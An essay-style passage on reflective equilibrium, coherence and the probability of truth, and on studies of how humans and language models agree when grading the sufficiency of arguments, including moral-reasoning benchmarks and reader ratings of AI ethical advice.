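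Rawls described moral theory as the study of the moral conceptions people hold or would hold, and set aside the question of which is correct. McPherson says that this only postpones the challenge. A wide equilibrium also has to take into account arguments about method, such as the psychologist Joshua Greene's argument that the psychological origins of typical judgments about rights and duties discredit them. People who use reflective equilibrium have to consider Greene's argument, but the method doesn't help them decide whether he is right.

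Joseph Raz objected in 1982 that reflective equilibrium is "not a method in moral philosophy at all", since it only recommends that our judgments be informed and consistent. Defenders can make the method more demanding by requiring that starting points and revisions be reasonable. McPherson replies that almost everybody who believes in moral inquiry accepts those requirements, and that the dispute is about what counts as reasonable.

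Scanlon accepts part of the charge. According to McPherson, he holds that the apparent alternatives to the method are "illusory", because anyone who proposes another way of justifying moral beliefs is offering one more argument to consider. The method then becomes the truism that we should consider the arguments for all possible views and assess them on their merits. But Scanlon denies that the method is completely empty, because it rules out a foundationalism on which only one special class of considered judgments has any initial justification.

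McPherson answers that this doesn't make the method inescapable. A coherentist can accommodate perception by noting that most people believe they should trust their senses, but a foundationalist who thinks perception justifies beliefs whatever people think of it still disagrees. Similarly, someone can hold that a moral judgment deserves weight whether or not the person making it would endorse giving it weight.

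Beisbart and Brun offer a different defence, that a general theory of justification should describe the structure of justification and leave the question of which intuitions to trust to other theories. Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, don't have to list the reliable processes either. This seems a fair answer for a theory of justification, but it doesn't help a reader who is trying to assess Greene's argument. If the method amounts only to Scanlon's truism, she must judge the argument on its merits, with no guidance from the method on how to do so.

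### Agreement and the probability of truth

Detectives believe a story more readily when several witnesses tell it separately. Philosophers have used the mathematics of testimony to ask when coherence makes a set of beliefs more likely to be true.

Suppose a reader is 50 per cent confident of Singer's principle and consults people whose moral judgment is only a little better than chance. Each person, independently of the others, would endorse the principle with a probability of 60 per cent if it were true and 40 per cent if it were false. After one endorsement, the reader's confidence should be 60 per cent. After two, it should be 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69 per cent. After five it should be 88 per cent, and after ten, 98 per cent.

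Now suppose each adviser would be just as likely to endorse the principle if it were false. Ten endorsements then leave her confidence at 50 per cent. If the advisers are a little better than chance but nine of them just repeat what the tenth told them, her confidence should rise only to 60 per cent. So agreement can provide strong support when each source has at least a little credibility and the sources don't simply share one another's errors.

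Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that a problem remains even with partly credible, independent sources. They showed that no ranking of sets of claims by coherence guarantees that the more coherent set is more likely to be true, even if the sets were equally probable beforehand and the sources are equally reliable. Here is an example with two sets of three claims:

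| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial chance that all three claims are true | 10% | 10% |
| Initial chance that exactly one is false | 20% | 30% |
| Initial chance that exactly two are false | 60% | 10% |
| Initial chance that all three are false | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that all are true, after reports from weak sources | 28% | 30% |
| Chance that all are true, after reports from good sources | 79% | 76% |

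The weak sources are half as likely to assert a claim if it is false as if it is true, and the good ones a tenth as likely. For set A with weak sources, we halve the chance of each possibility once for every claim that is false in it, which gives 0.10/(0.10 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.0125), or 28 per cent. Set B is more probable with weak sources, and set A is more probable with good ones. The coherence of each set depends on how its claims are related, which is the same in both comparisons. So whichever set we call more coherent will be less probable in one of them.

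Erik Olsson reached a similar result in *Against Coherence* (2005) with just two witnesses who assert the same thing. In his model, each witness is either fully reliable or guessing, and nobody knows which. If two guessers are unlikely to hit on the same surprising claim, their agreement is a sign that they aren't guessing. Suppose each witness has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable, and the chance that a guesser asserts a claim equals the claim's initial probability. Two reports then raise a claim from 10 per cent to 58, and a claim from 50 per cent to 69. But if the chance of reliability is 80 per cent, the initially less likely claim ends up slightly more probable, at 99.5 per cent against 98.8. No measure of coherence can predict both rankings, because the reports fit together in the same way each time.

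These theorems show that the value of coherence depends on the sources and that nobody can work it out from the contents of the beliefs, but not that coherence is worthless. To apply the theorems to ethics, we have to read the probabilities as a reader's degrees of confidence, because basic moral truths, as Kauppinen and Hirvelä note, are usually thought to be necessary, and a necessary truth has a probability of 1 whatever the evidence.

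A defender of Singer's principle might add four more rescue cases to the pond. If readers' judgments about all five cases come from the same habit of picturing a one-off emergency, as Timmerman suspects of the pond, the extra cases add little support, and it would be a mistake to count them as independent evidence. Daniels's independence constraint guards against a similar mistake.

### Order and framing in philosophers' judgments

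Psychologists can help determine whether moral judgments are partly credible and independent. In 2015 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman published an experiment with professional philosophers and a comparison group of other academics. The participants judged versions of the trolley problem presented in different orders. They also considered how to respond to a deadly disease, with the same outcomes described either as lives saved or as deaths.

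The philosophers' answers depended substantially on the order and the wording, no less than the other academics' did. The researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider variants of the case and other ways of describing it, but this didn't reduce the effects. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issues in question.

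This counts against the hope that Rawls's conditions will remove unreliable judgments, since these people were presumably calm, had nothing to gain, and had thought about such cases before. Kauppinen and Hirvelä accept that prompting people to reflect seems to make little difference in other studies too. Some defenders of reflective equilibrium would drop the filter anyway. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that the method can secure reasonable commitments without a strong external filter. David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that intuitions "are simply opinions", to be brought into equilibrium with our other opinions.

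The experiment casts more doubt on the independence of moral judgments than on their credibility. If the first case someone reads alters her judgment about the second, the two judgments aren't independent evidence, and their agreement supports them less than it appears to. But the experiment doesn't show that moral judgments have no credibility. Trolley cases are hard, and it would be surprising if many people changed their minds about the drowning child after reading about something else first. Even a judgment that wavers can be more reliable than chance.

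McPherson also concludes from earlier experiments of the same kind that there may be no fact about what a person would believe in wide equilibrium. She could meet all the reasonable moral arguments in a vast number of orders. If the order affects what she ends up believing, there may only be facts about what she would believe after meeting them in a particular order. A grader can't try every order, but she can reread one argument with its cases rearranged and see whether it still convinces her.

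### Simulated people who start apart

Critics have long suspected that people who start with different beliefs will end up in different equilibria, and that almost anybody could justify almost anything. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, tested this with the formal model that Beisbart, Betz and Brun published in 2021. A computer generated 13,000 random structures of arguments connecting seven sentences, and two sets of starting commitments for each structure, as if two people were thinking separately about the same topic.

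Freivogel considered only the simulated people who reached a full equilibrium, just over half of the 26,000. Of these, 77 per cent could reach only one result from their starting point, however they broke ties between equally good options. In 2,444 of the pairs, both people had only one possible result, and in 648 of these (27 per cent) they reached the same one.

Many people who didn't reach the same result still came closer together. Freivogel called two positions compatible if a person could combine them without contradiction. Only 7 per cent of the pairs of starting positions were compatible, compared with 31 per cent of the pairs of results. Typical pairs also became slightly more similar when compared sentence by sentence. But 17 per cent of the compatible starting pairs became incompatible.

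The increase from 7 to 31 per cent probably overstates how much people's views converged. A position that contradicts itself is automatically incompatible with every other, and many of the random starting positions contradicted themselves, whereas no full equilibrium does. Some of the increase must therefore come from people removing contradictions from their own beliefs, and would have happened even if their views had not moved closer together.

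To test whether reflective equilibrium could justify any belief, Freivogel took 30 structures and ran the model from all 2,186 possible starting positions in each. In a typical structure, 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different full equilibria. Yet in all 30 structures, every sentence was accepted in some full equilibrium and denied in another. So someone with suitable starting beliefs could justify any of the seven sentences, or its negation.

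Freivogel thinks this isn't a serious problem, because people who discover that others have reached very different equilibria should take that as a reason to think again. That is good advice, but the simulated people couldn't follow it, since they never learned of one another's results. They might still have disagreed if they had.

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) reached a less encouraging result with a different model. Their simulated people consider cases one at a time and try to fit a principle to them. A case is a list of features that are present or absent, and a principle covers a central case and every case similar enough to it. If an intuition conflicts with the principle, a person can move the central case, change how similar other cases must be to it, drop the intuition, or put the case off until later.

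People with the same intuitions can come to accept different principles. Suppose two readers think that one ought to help in a case like Singer's pond, where the victim is near, nobody else can help, helping requires little sacrifice, and the emergency happens once. They adopt the principle that one ought to help in any case that differs from the pond in at most one of these features. Then they meet a victim who is far away and needs help repeatedly, though again nobody else can help and the sacrifice is small. Both feel that they ought to help, but this case differs from the pond in two features, so each reader replaces the pond with a new central case. One chooses a case like the pond except that the victim is far away, and the other chooses a case like the pond except that the emergency recurs. Both revised principles fit both judgments. But if the next victim is far away, needs help once,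 and has other people who could provide it, only the first reader's principle requires her to help.

In the full model, cases have five features, which allows 128 principles besides the trivial ones that cover everything or nothing. Two people who picked principles at random would agree less than 1 per cent of the time. Baumgaertner and Lassiter found that people left to themselves tended to diverge, and could still diverge when they shared intuitions, started with the same principle and handled conflicts in similar ways. They infer that real communities agree largely because their members talk to one another.

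The model is simplified in ways that help each person reach an equilibrium. One simplification, that nobody can reconsider a case after classifying it, may also keep people from converging. Rawls allowed people to reconsider any judgment, and Freivogel's simulated people could do so. But the example of the two readers doesn't depend on this restriction, since neither has any reason to reconsider a judgment.

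Two careful readers of a single argument can accept the same counterexample, repair their principles sensibly, and still disagree about the next case. A grader can establish that the counterexample refutes the original principle, but she can't conclude that it supports the author's preferred repair unless the author gives some reason for choosing that repair over others.

### Tests of conservatism

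If Brandt was right about reshuffling, people who use the method should end up with roughly the beliefs they started with. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel compared the formal model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One finds the smallest set of principles that captures the starting commitments and adopts exactly what follows from them. The other keeps the starting commitments if they are consistent and otherwise gives up one at random.

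The comparison covered 11,250 simulations, with 225 structures, 25 starting positions for each, and two sets of weights. Freivogel measured how far people moved from their starting commitments, how often they remained inconsistent, and how simple their principles became. Depending on the weights, the model did worse or better than a conservative procedure on the first two measures, and about as well or better on the third. It generally did well when the weights favoured systematic theories that account for a person's commitments.

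Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium isn't too conservative. A more cautious conclusion is that it needn't be, since the result depends on the weights, as it did in the three-sentence version of Singer's argument. A person might also move a long way from decent but untidy views towards a simple and terrible theory, so a large change isn't necessarily an improvement.

As Freivogel (2023) acknowledges in *Virtuously Circular*, nothing in the model represents the credibility that a commitment has independently of the others, so a judgment in favour of random killing would count as much as any other. Freivogel suggests that modellers could give each commitment a number for its credibility, but they would then have to decide where the number comes from and whether it can change during the process. The simulations therefore bear on whether people will change their minds and agree, but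 they don't answer Brandt's original question about credibility.

### Equilibrium without pure coherentism

Beisbart and Brun accept Brandt's point that coherence can't create credibility. On their account, a position in reflective equilibrium must be coherent, serve the person's goals in theorising, such as simplicity and wide scope, and respect the beliefs she started with. Some of its commitments must also have some credibility that doesn't come from their fit with the others. They point out that Goodman had already accepted something like this in 1952.

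This makes their view a weak form of foundationalism. Independent credibility is necessary but never enough, because a belief must also belong to an equilibrium, or something close to one. They leave open how much credibility is needed, and assume that coherence can make up the rest. The example of the ten advisers shows that this is possible in principle. Each adviser alone justifies only 60 per cent confidence, but together they can justify 98 per cent, although moral judgments are rarely as independent as those advisers were.

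Critics say that a person who treats her judgments as credible may be wrong to do so. Beisbart and Brun reply that normal people are reasonably good at recognising what is credible, and that everybody except a sceptic has to assume so. The experiments on order and wording are some evidence against the first claim for difficult cases, though not for easy ones.

Beisbart and Brun also say that the method aims at understanding rather than knowledge. Theories with a few errors can still help people understand a subject, so it matters less if coherence doesn't always make a theory more likely to be true. This argument is more persuasive for philosophers comparing theories than for a reader of Singer deciding what to do with her savings, because she wants to know whether she really ought to give them away.

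On their view, a single argument can have some force of its own. If its premises are independently credible and support its conclusion, the conclusion gains some credibility. A grader can say that the argument has this force, but not that it fully justifies its conclusion, because no argument can do that without the rest of a position.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä also think that in the best version of the method, starting judgments must already be partly justified, and coherence then strengthens this justification. For them, a judgment counts as considered only if the person formed it in a way that is in fact generally reliable. She might therefore have a perfectly coherent set of beliefs and mistakenly think they are justified.

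Kauppinen and Hirvelä then raise a problem for any view that makes coherence necessary for justification. Suppose someone knows, and is therefore justified in believing, that it is wrong for a military unit to bomb civilians who neither pose a threat nor are responsible for one. She might also accept a mistaken moral theory that permits the bombing, so that her beliefs don't cohere. She then lacks an understanding of why the bombing is wrong and what would have to change for it to be permissible. They suggest that reflective equilibrium is the best available way to gain that understanding, even if some beliefs can be justified without it.

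If they are right about this case, a short argument can sometimes justify its conclusion without support from a wider system. Someone who knows that bombing such civilians is wrong, and learns that a planned raid would do it, has all she needs to conclude that the raid would be wrong. Singer's argument doesn't justify its conclusion this way for most readers. They may well know that starvation is bad and that they ought to save the drowning child, but few could claim the same knowledge of his principle, which the argument needs to connect the child to the refugees.

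## How well people and language models agree on sufficiency

If a grader can tell from a single argument whether its premises are enough for its conclusion, other trained graders should usually reach the same verdict. Computational linguists have tested this since 2017, partly because they wanted programs that could give students feedback on essays. Agreement among human graders was fairly high in one of the two main studies and not much better than chance in the other.

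### Marks for debate texts

Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts from their own team grade 320 debate posts, 20 on each of 16 issues, such as evolution versus creation and whether to ban plastic water bottles. The experts graded each post on 15 qualities, including clarity, emotional appeal and both kinds of sufficiency.

Raw agreement can be misleading. If three graders chose marks from 1 to 3 at random, at least two of them would agree on 78 per cent of the texts. The researchers therefore used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the graders' actual disagreement with the amount we would expect if someone shuffled their marks among the texts:

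alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Alpha is 1 if the graders always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict, and negative if they agree less often than that. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) cites Krippendorff's own standard, under which an alpha of at least 0.8 is good enough and values between 0.667 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions.

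*Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* gives an alpha of 0.27 for local sufficiency and 0.17 for global sufficiency across all three graders. The two who agreed most reached 0.44 and 0.27. In a pilot with seven graders, 20 comments and simpler guidelines, alpha was no higher than 0.22 for any of the 15 qualities.

The figures for global sufficiency show why the correction matters. All three graders agreed on the mark for 45 per cent of the texts, compared with 37 per cent for local sufficiency. But 231 of the 304 argumentative texts got a majority mark of 1, the lowest, for global sufficiency, so the graders would often have agreed just by giving almost everything a 1. The only post with the top mark opposed a ban on water bottles and answered the objection about plastic waste by pointing out that compostable bottles were coming onto the market.

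In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) trained a program to predict the graders' average marks from measures of a text's length, such as its number of words and sentences. For local sufficiency, its average error was 0.30 points, compared with 0.39 for guessing the average every time. Adding information about vocabulary, style and evidence didn't reduce the error. Length has some bearing on sufficiency, because a two-line post has little room for reasons. But the graders may also have given longer posts credit for reasons that added nothing, and Wachsmuth and Werner thought the bias towards length called the marks' validity into question.

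### Yes or no for student essays

In *Recognizing Insufficiently Supported Arguments in Argumentative Essays*, Stab and Gurevych (2017) got much better agreement by asking a simpler question. They had annotators label 1,029 arguments from 402 student essays as sufficient or insufficient. In one insufficient argument, a student claimed that tourism harms the natural habitats of the countries people visit, citing only the damage visitors do to the Great Barrier Reef.

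Three annotators independently labelled 433 of the arguments and agreed 91 per cent of the time. Alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 62 per cent agreement. A neural network that Stab and Gurevych trained on the labels reached 84 per cent accuracy, compared with the annotators' 91 per cent agreement with one another.

The difference from the debate texts has several likely causes. A yes-or-no label leaves less room for disagreement than a three-point scale. The annotators had also practised together on 20 arguments, using guidelines that the researchers had worked out on 64 others, and they judged only one quality instead of 15. The students often made the same mistake, generalising from one example or from personal experience, and the words that best distinguished the two classes included "example", "my" and "friend".

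A later study suggests that the annotators' task and training mattered a lot. Gurcke, Alshomary and Wachsmuth (2021), in *Assessing the Sufficiency of Arguments through Conclusion Generation*, asked five people with backgrounds in economics, computer science and health to rate 100 of the same student arguments on a five-point scale. Alpha was only 0.23. The finer scale probably explains some of the drop, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

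So people can learn to spot a particular gap and then agree on which arguments have it. This is roughly what Hoffmann and Catrambone claimed when they said some arguments are objectively bad. It is much less clear that graders agree on how much support is enough when an argument has no such gap.

Stab and Gurevych also looked at why their annotators disagreed. One student wrote that watching too much television "can" harm communication skills, and gave the example of children who prefer cartoons to meeting their classmates. A single example may be enough to show that something can happen, but annotators tended to overlook the "can" and hastily label such arguments insufficient. In this case at least one annotator had made a mistake that someone could have pointed out. Another student wrote that big cities provide "many" opportunities and listed jobs, bars, clubs, shopping malls and cinemas.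 Whether that list is enough depends on how many counts as "many", which annotators can't settle by rereading the argument.

The annotators may also disagree more about premises than about sufficiency, which would fit the view that a reader's other beliefs mainly affect which premises she accepts. When two annotators judged the premises of 100 essay arguments, their agreement, measured by a similar statistic called kappa, was 0.44 on relevance and 0.26 on acceptability. However, only about one premise in seven was unacceptable, and kappa corrects for chance in a way that tends to lower scores when faults are rare. In the debate corpus, the three graders agreed slightly more on the acceptability of premises (0.33) than on local sufficiency (0.27).

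### Generating a conclusion from the premises

Sufficiency is a relation between premises and a conclusion, so a grader should need both to judge it. Gurcke and colleagues reasoned that if an argument's premises are sufficient, a language model should be able to infer the conclusion from them. They removed the conclusion from each student argument, had a model write a new one, and gave the result to a second program to classify as sufficient or insufficient.

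The generated conclusions were plausible. The five human raters found the premises about as sufficient for them as for the students' own conclusions, with average ratings of 2.87 out of 5 for the generated conclusions and 2.92 for the students'. The classifier had a macro F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the two classes equal weight, of 0.876 on the plain text of the arguments and 0.885 with the premises and conclusions marked. Adding the generated conclusions brought no further improvement.

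More surprisingly, the classifier scored 0.875 when the researchers deleted the conclusion without replacing it, and 0.553 when they gave it only the conclusion. It could therefore predict from the premises alone whether annotators would call them sufficient to support the conclusion.

So a program can match human labels very well without assessing the relation the labels are supposed to describe. The annotators may still have read the conclusions carefully, even if a program could predict their labels from phrases such as "for example". Gurcke and colleagues concluded that the available data barely allow anyone to study sufficiency as theorists define it.

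The same weakness would be serious in a program that graded moral arguments. The short famine argument may be enough to show that you ought to give something, but not nearly enough to show that you ought to give up every luxury. A classifier that ignored the conclusion would give both versions the same mark.

The generated conclusions may still be useful to a human grader, because comparing one with the original can show how far the original goes beyond its premises. One student argued that everyone should develop a hobby to express their emotions, on the grounds that playing the guitar made the student feel better. The model instead concluded that playing an instrument "is very important to me", which those premises support far better. For 29 of the 50 insufficient arguments, the model wrote a conclusion that the researchers judged sufficiently supported, usually about a different subject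 or more specific than the original.

### Language models as graders

In 2024, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* compared GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 with the three experts who had marked the debate corpus. Each model marked every text at least three times. When the models used the experts' definitions to mark local sufficiency, agreement between runs (alpha) was 0.69 for GPT-3.5 and 0.97 for PaLM 2, compared with 0.27 between the experts.

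Agreement between runs of one model is more like a single grader's consistency with herself than like agreement between colleagues. The more informative test used only texts that all three experts had marked the same, 113 for local sufficiency and 136 for global. GPT-3.5 disagreed with the experts systematically on both kinds of sufficiency. One likely cause is that it mostly gave middling or high marks, whereas the experts often gave the lowest. PaLM 2's marks were generally closer to the experts'.

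The study also found that adding five PaLM 2 marks to the experts' marks raised alpha over all 15 qualities from 0.40 to 0.50, and recommended using models as additional annotators. But adding just one PaLM 2 mark lowered alpha to 0.37. Alpha probably rose with more marks mostly because the PaLM 2 marks were nearly identical to one another.

Researchers have since tested many newer models. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) compared eleven models on 46 tasks involving arguments and found that assessing quality was the hardest of the skills they tested. GPT-4.1, the best of the eleven, averaged 0.48 on quality tasks when given a few examples, compared with 0.56 on reasoning about arguments and 0.66 on recognising perspectives. It scored 0.50 when rating texts from the 2017 corpus as low, medium or high without any training, while the best models with extra training reached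 0.56. These scores are low partly because the experts disagree with each other, so an expert who tried to predict the others' marks wouldn't come close to 1 either.

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, asked twelve openly available models which of two arguments was better. In one version, they instructed the models to consider whether the premises were acceptable, relevant and sufficient before judging an argument's logic. The best model agreed with human crowd workers at a kappa of 0.49. Only one worker had judged each pair, so it is unknown whether a second worker would have agreed with the first more closely than the model did.

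De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) make that comparison in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They used a 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 to judge the 2017 texts, and measured agreement by how similarly two graders ranked them. By this measure, the model agreed with the three experts about as well (0.45 to 0.47) as they agreed with one another (0.43 to 0.55).

On a larger collection of crowd-rated arguments, the same model chose the argument people preferred in 95 per cent of the pairs where their preference was strong, not counting the pairs it left undecided. The figure was only 57 per cent for pairs where people had little or no preference. People and models seem to recognise the same clear cases, as Blair's account of sufficiency would lead us to expect.

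The 2026 studies of argument quality include sufficiency in a broader score, so they don't show whether models have become better at judging it. *Consistency Is Not Validity*, for example, has the model consider all 15 qualities but give verdicts only on logic, rhetoric, dialectic and overall quality. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) measures sufficiency separately, but there it means that passages taken from a human rights case are enough to explain the court's decision. Most models' agreement with a legal expert was only fair, with kappas between 0.2 and 0.4, and the sample of 30 documents was too small for these figures to be reliable.

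Human experts sometimes do no better. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two legal experts read pairs of arguments for the same side of a case and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance.

### Belief bias

Some disagreement about support may really be disagreement about conclusions. For example, "All birds can fly and penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is a valid argument, while "All roses are plants and some plants have thorns, so some roses have thorns" is not. Many people are tempted to judge them the other way round because they know that penguins can't fly and that roses have thorns. Psychologists call this belief bias, and Evans, Barston and Pollard published a well-known study of it in 1983.

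Language models have a similar tendency. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models picked plausible conclusions as valid whether or not they followed from the premises. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found significant belief bias in most of the models it tested.

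A 2026 research competition set out to measure the effect using 960 arguments, balanced so that valid and invalid ones were believable equally often (*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, 2026). Systems lost points if believability influenced their verdicts. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found a strong effect in a small model with four billion parameters, but warns that the competition's data and measures may not always separate a real effect from noise. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) substantially reduced the effect by first converting each argument into an abstract structure.

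Even for validity, a grader's beliefs about the premises and conclusion provide some evidence, though they mostly contaminate a judgment that should concern only the link between the two. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that an argument's premises are all true and 90 per cent sure that its conclusion is false. She must then be at least 80 per cent sure that it has true premises and a false conclusion, which no valid argument has. Before she checks the inference, she can therefore be at most 20 per cent confident that the argument is valid.

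But she can check whether the argument is valid, for example by replacing "birds" and "penguins" with letters. If it is, she has to revise her view of the premises or the conclusion. Her suspicion was a good reason to check carefully, but she shouldn't mark the argument invalid because of it after checking. And if the test tells her to assume the premises, she shouldn't use her knowledge of penguins at all.

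Defeasible arguments are different, because replacing their words with letters removes most of what makes them strong or weak. Suppose two shoppers agree that an organic orange is nine times as likely as an ordinary one to have an "organic" sticker. The first thought beforehand that half the oranges in the shop were organic, so when she sees a sticker on an orange, she should be 90 per cent confident that it is organic. The second thought that only a tenth were, so she should be 50 per cent confident. Only the first has enough reason to draw the conclusion, although both give the sticker the same weight as evidence.

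Wachsmuth and colleagues call an argument locally sufficient if it gives enough support to make drawing its conclusion rational. A grader who starts out doubting the conclusion can therefore reasonably require more support. A libertarian who is confident that nobody has a duty to help strangers may be applying the definition correctly when she gives the short famine argument a low mark.

She would be biased if she also denied that the refugees' hunger was any reason to give, merely because she rejected the conclusion. To distinguish this bias from a fair judgment that the reasons are insufficient, a grader could record separately how much support the reasons add and whether they are enough given her other beliefs. She could also name the belief that weakens the support. For example, the belief that the lorries can't get through explains why the fund's appeal gives you less reason to contribute,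 while the belief that you ought not to give simply rejects the conclusion.

We can't tell from the 2017 marks which of these happened, because the corpus records the experts' marks but not their opinions about evolution or bottled water. Their marks for local sufficiency correlated at 0.53 with their marks for the acceptability of the premises, although the two qualities are defined separately. The experts may have confused them, or people who choose good premises may also tend to provide enough of them.

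A model judge does not always give higher marks to the side that models favour. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports debates in which a model judge tended to prefer arguments that went against the debating models' prior beliefs, rating them as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. This isn't a direct test of belief bias, because the judge may not have shared the debaters' beliefs.

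### Agreement and correctness

Most of the arguments in these studies aren't purely moral. Some of the debate topics have a moral side, but whether tourism damages habitats or cloning would help transplant patients is largely a factual question. People might agree less about the sufficiency of arguments for moral conclusions, since they have no laboratory test to help align their standards. They might also agree more, if their moral differences mostly concern premises. Wachsmuth and colleagues give an example that fits the second possibility, an argument that even murderers have an inalienable right to life, which execution violates. They say the logic seems fine, and they expect people who object to reject the premise about rights.

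High agreement on moral arguments wouldn't prove that the graders were right, because graders who follow the same guidelines will share any mistakes in them. Models can share mistakes too. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested five model judges on material such as summaries and answers to health questions. Clarifying the instructions made the judges agree more with one another, but not more with people.

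In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a smaller Gemma model on dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding it for arguments that it rated highly itself. After training, the model changed its verdicts on hard moral cases less often when the researchers reversed the order of the options, but it was slightly worse at identifying the morals of fables.

Low agreement also doesn't show that questions of sufficiency have no right answer. The annotators who overlooked the word "can" had misread the argument and could have corrected themselves by rereading it. In the disagreement over "many", both sides may have been reasonable. An average or majority mark hides the difference between a misreading and a reasonable disagreement, which is one reason Romberg and colleagues want researchers to keep every grader's marks. Only 24 of the datasets they reviewed include them.

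## What follows for grading moral arguments written by AI

The experts who marked the 2017 debate texts had to give a single mark for a quality as broad as sufficiency. One test of moral reasoning in language models instead breaks that judgment into small yes-or-no questions.

### Scoring against written criteria

For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 moral dilemmas and recruited 53 people with a background in moral philosophy to write criteria for judging responses to each. In some dilemmas a person wants advice, for instance on whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend cooked. In others an AI agent must decide by itself what to do. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma, with weights from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A response scores 100 if it meets every criterion with a positive weight and none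 with a negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse. A language model decides which criteria each response meets.

Two human experts checked which criteria were met by responses to 100 of the dilemmas, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.75. This is much higher than the agreement on local sufficiency in the debate texts, even allowing for the different statistic. Apparently, people agree more readily on whether a text mentions a particular stakeholder than on whether its reasons are sufficient.

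*MoReBench* scores one text at a time and is designed not to score its conclusion. To check this, the researchers had experts write strong reasoning for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, which isn't a significant difference, though 30 dilemmas are too few to rule out a small bias. The result fits Govier's view that there can be cogent arguments on both sides of a question.

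The largest group of criteria, 39 per cent, is about identifying the relevant considerations. Another 24 per cent are about explaining how those considerations bear on one another, which is the closest the benchmark comes to measuring sufficiency. The 14 models in the main comparison did worst on this second group. Their reasoning met 48 per cent of these criteria on average, compared with 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice.

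Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think these results make models look worse than they are. Under the benchmark's own instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good responses would include. Zhu and Lazar found that 44 per cent of the criteria they checked broke this rule, often because a criterion combined several points or required a response to put its point in a particular way. They had two language models rewrite those criteria in more general terms, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

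The rise shows how much a score depends on the wording of the criteria. It is weaker evidence that the models reason well, because a more general criterion is easier to meet. After the rewriting, a model with only four billion parameters scored 89, about the same as models many times its size. Zhu and Lazar also accept that scoring by criteria can't test whether a response's recommendation coheres with its main argument. A response could therefore mention every important consideration and then recommend something that none of them supports.

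### Asking readers what they think

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes a study in which Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 ordinary readers in the United States to rate advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The readers rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

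Most of those readers had no training in ethics, so Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, added a panel of academics and clergy. They also gave the older GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, to reduce the effect of style. Readers found the model's advice and Appiah's about equally useful. When they chose between two pieces of advice without knowing who wrote them, they picked the model's 57 per cent of the time. The experts picked it 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so the result shows little more than that they had no strong preference for Appiah.

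Readers in these studies score a single text together with its conclusion. A reader who thinks the advice is wrong can mark the text down even if the reasoning is good, and one who likes the advice may not examine the reasoning at all. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that it is "wrongheaded" to trust the casual average judgment of crowd workers over Appiah's (*AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*).

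Ratings also depend on things that don't affect how well an argument's premises support its conclusion. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its lead. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes a similar criticism of an earlier study that compared a model with undergraduates. In the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 53 per cent preferred Appiah's advice when they knew who had written each piece, compared with 46 per cent when they didn't. *A moral Turing test* likewise found that people agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written, whoever had actually written them. An author's name may be some evidence that the premises are true, but it doesn't change how well they support the conclusion.

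### Why being convinced is weak evidence

Christian Terwiesch, one of Meincke's co-authors, told Scientific American that someone skilled at persuasion can also persuade people that their advice is good. A large study of AI persuasion suggests that this is a serious problem for anyone who grades arguments by their effect on readers.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a human or an AI, and rate it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, conversations with AI moved people about 14 points towards the proposal, while conversations with elite competitive debaters, some of them world champions, moved them about 8.

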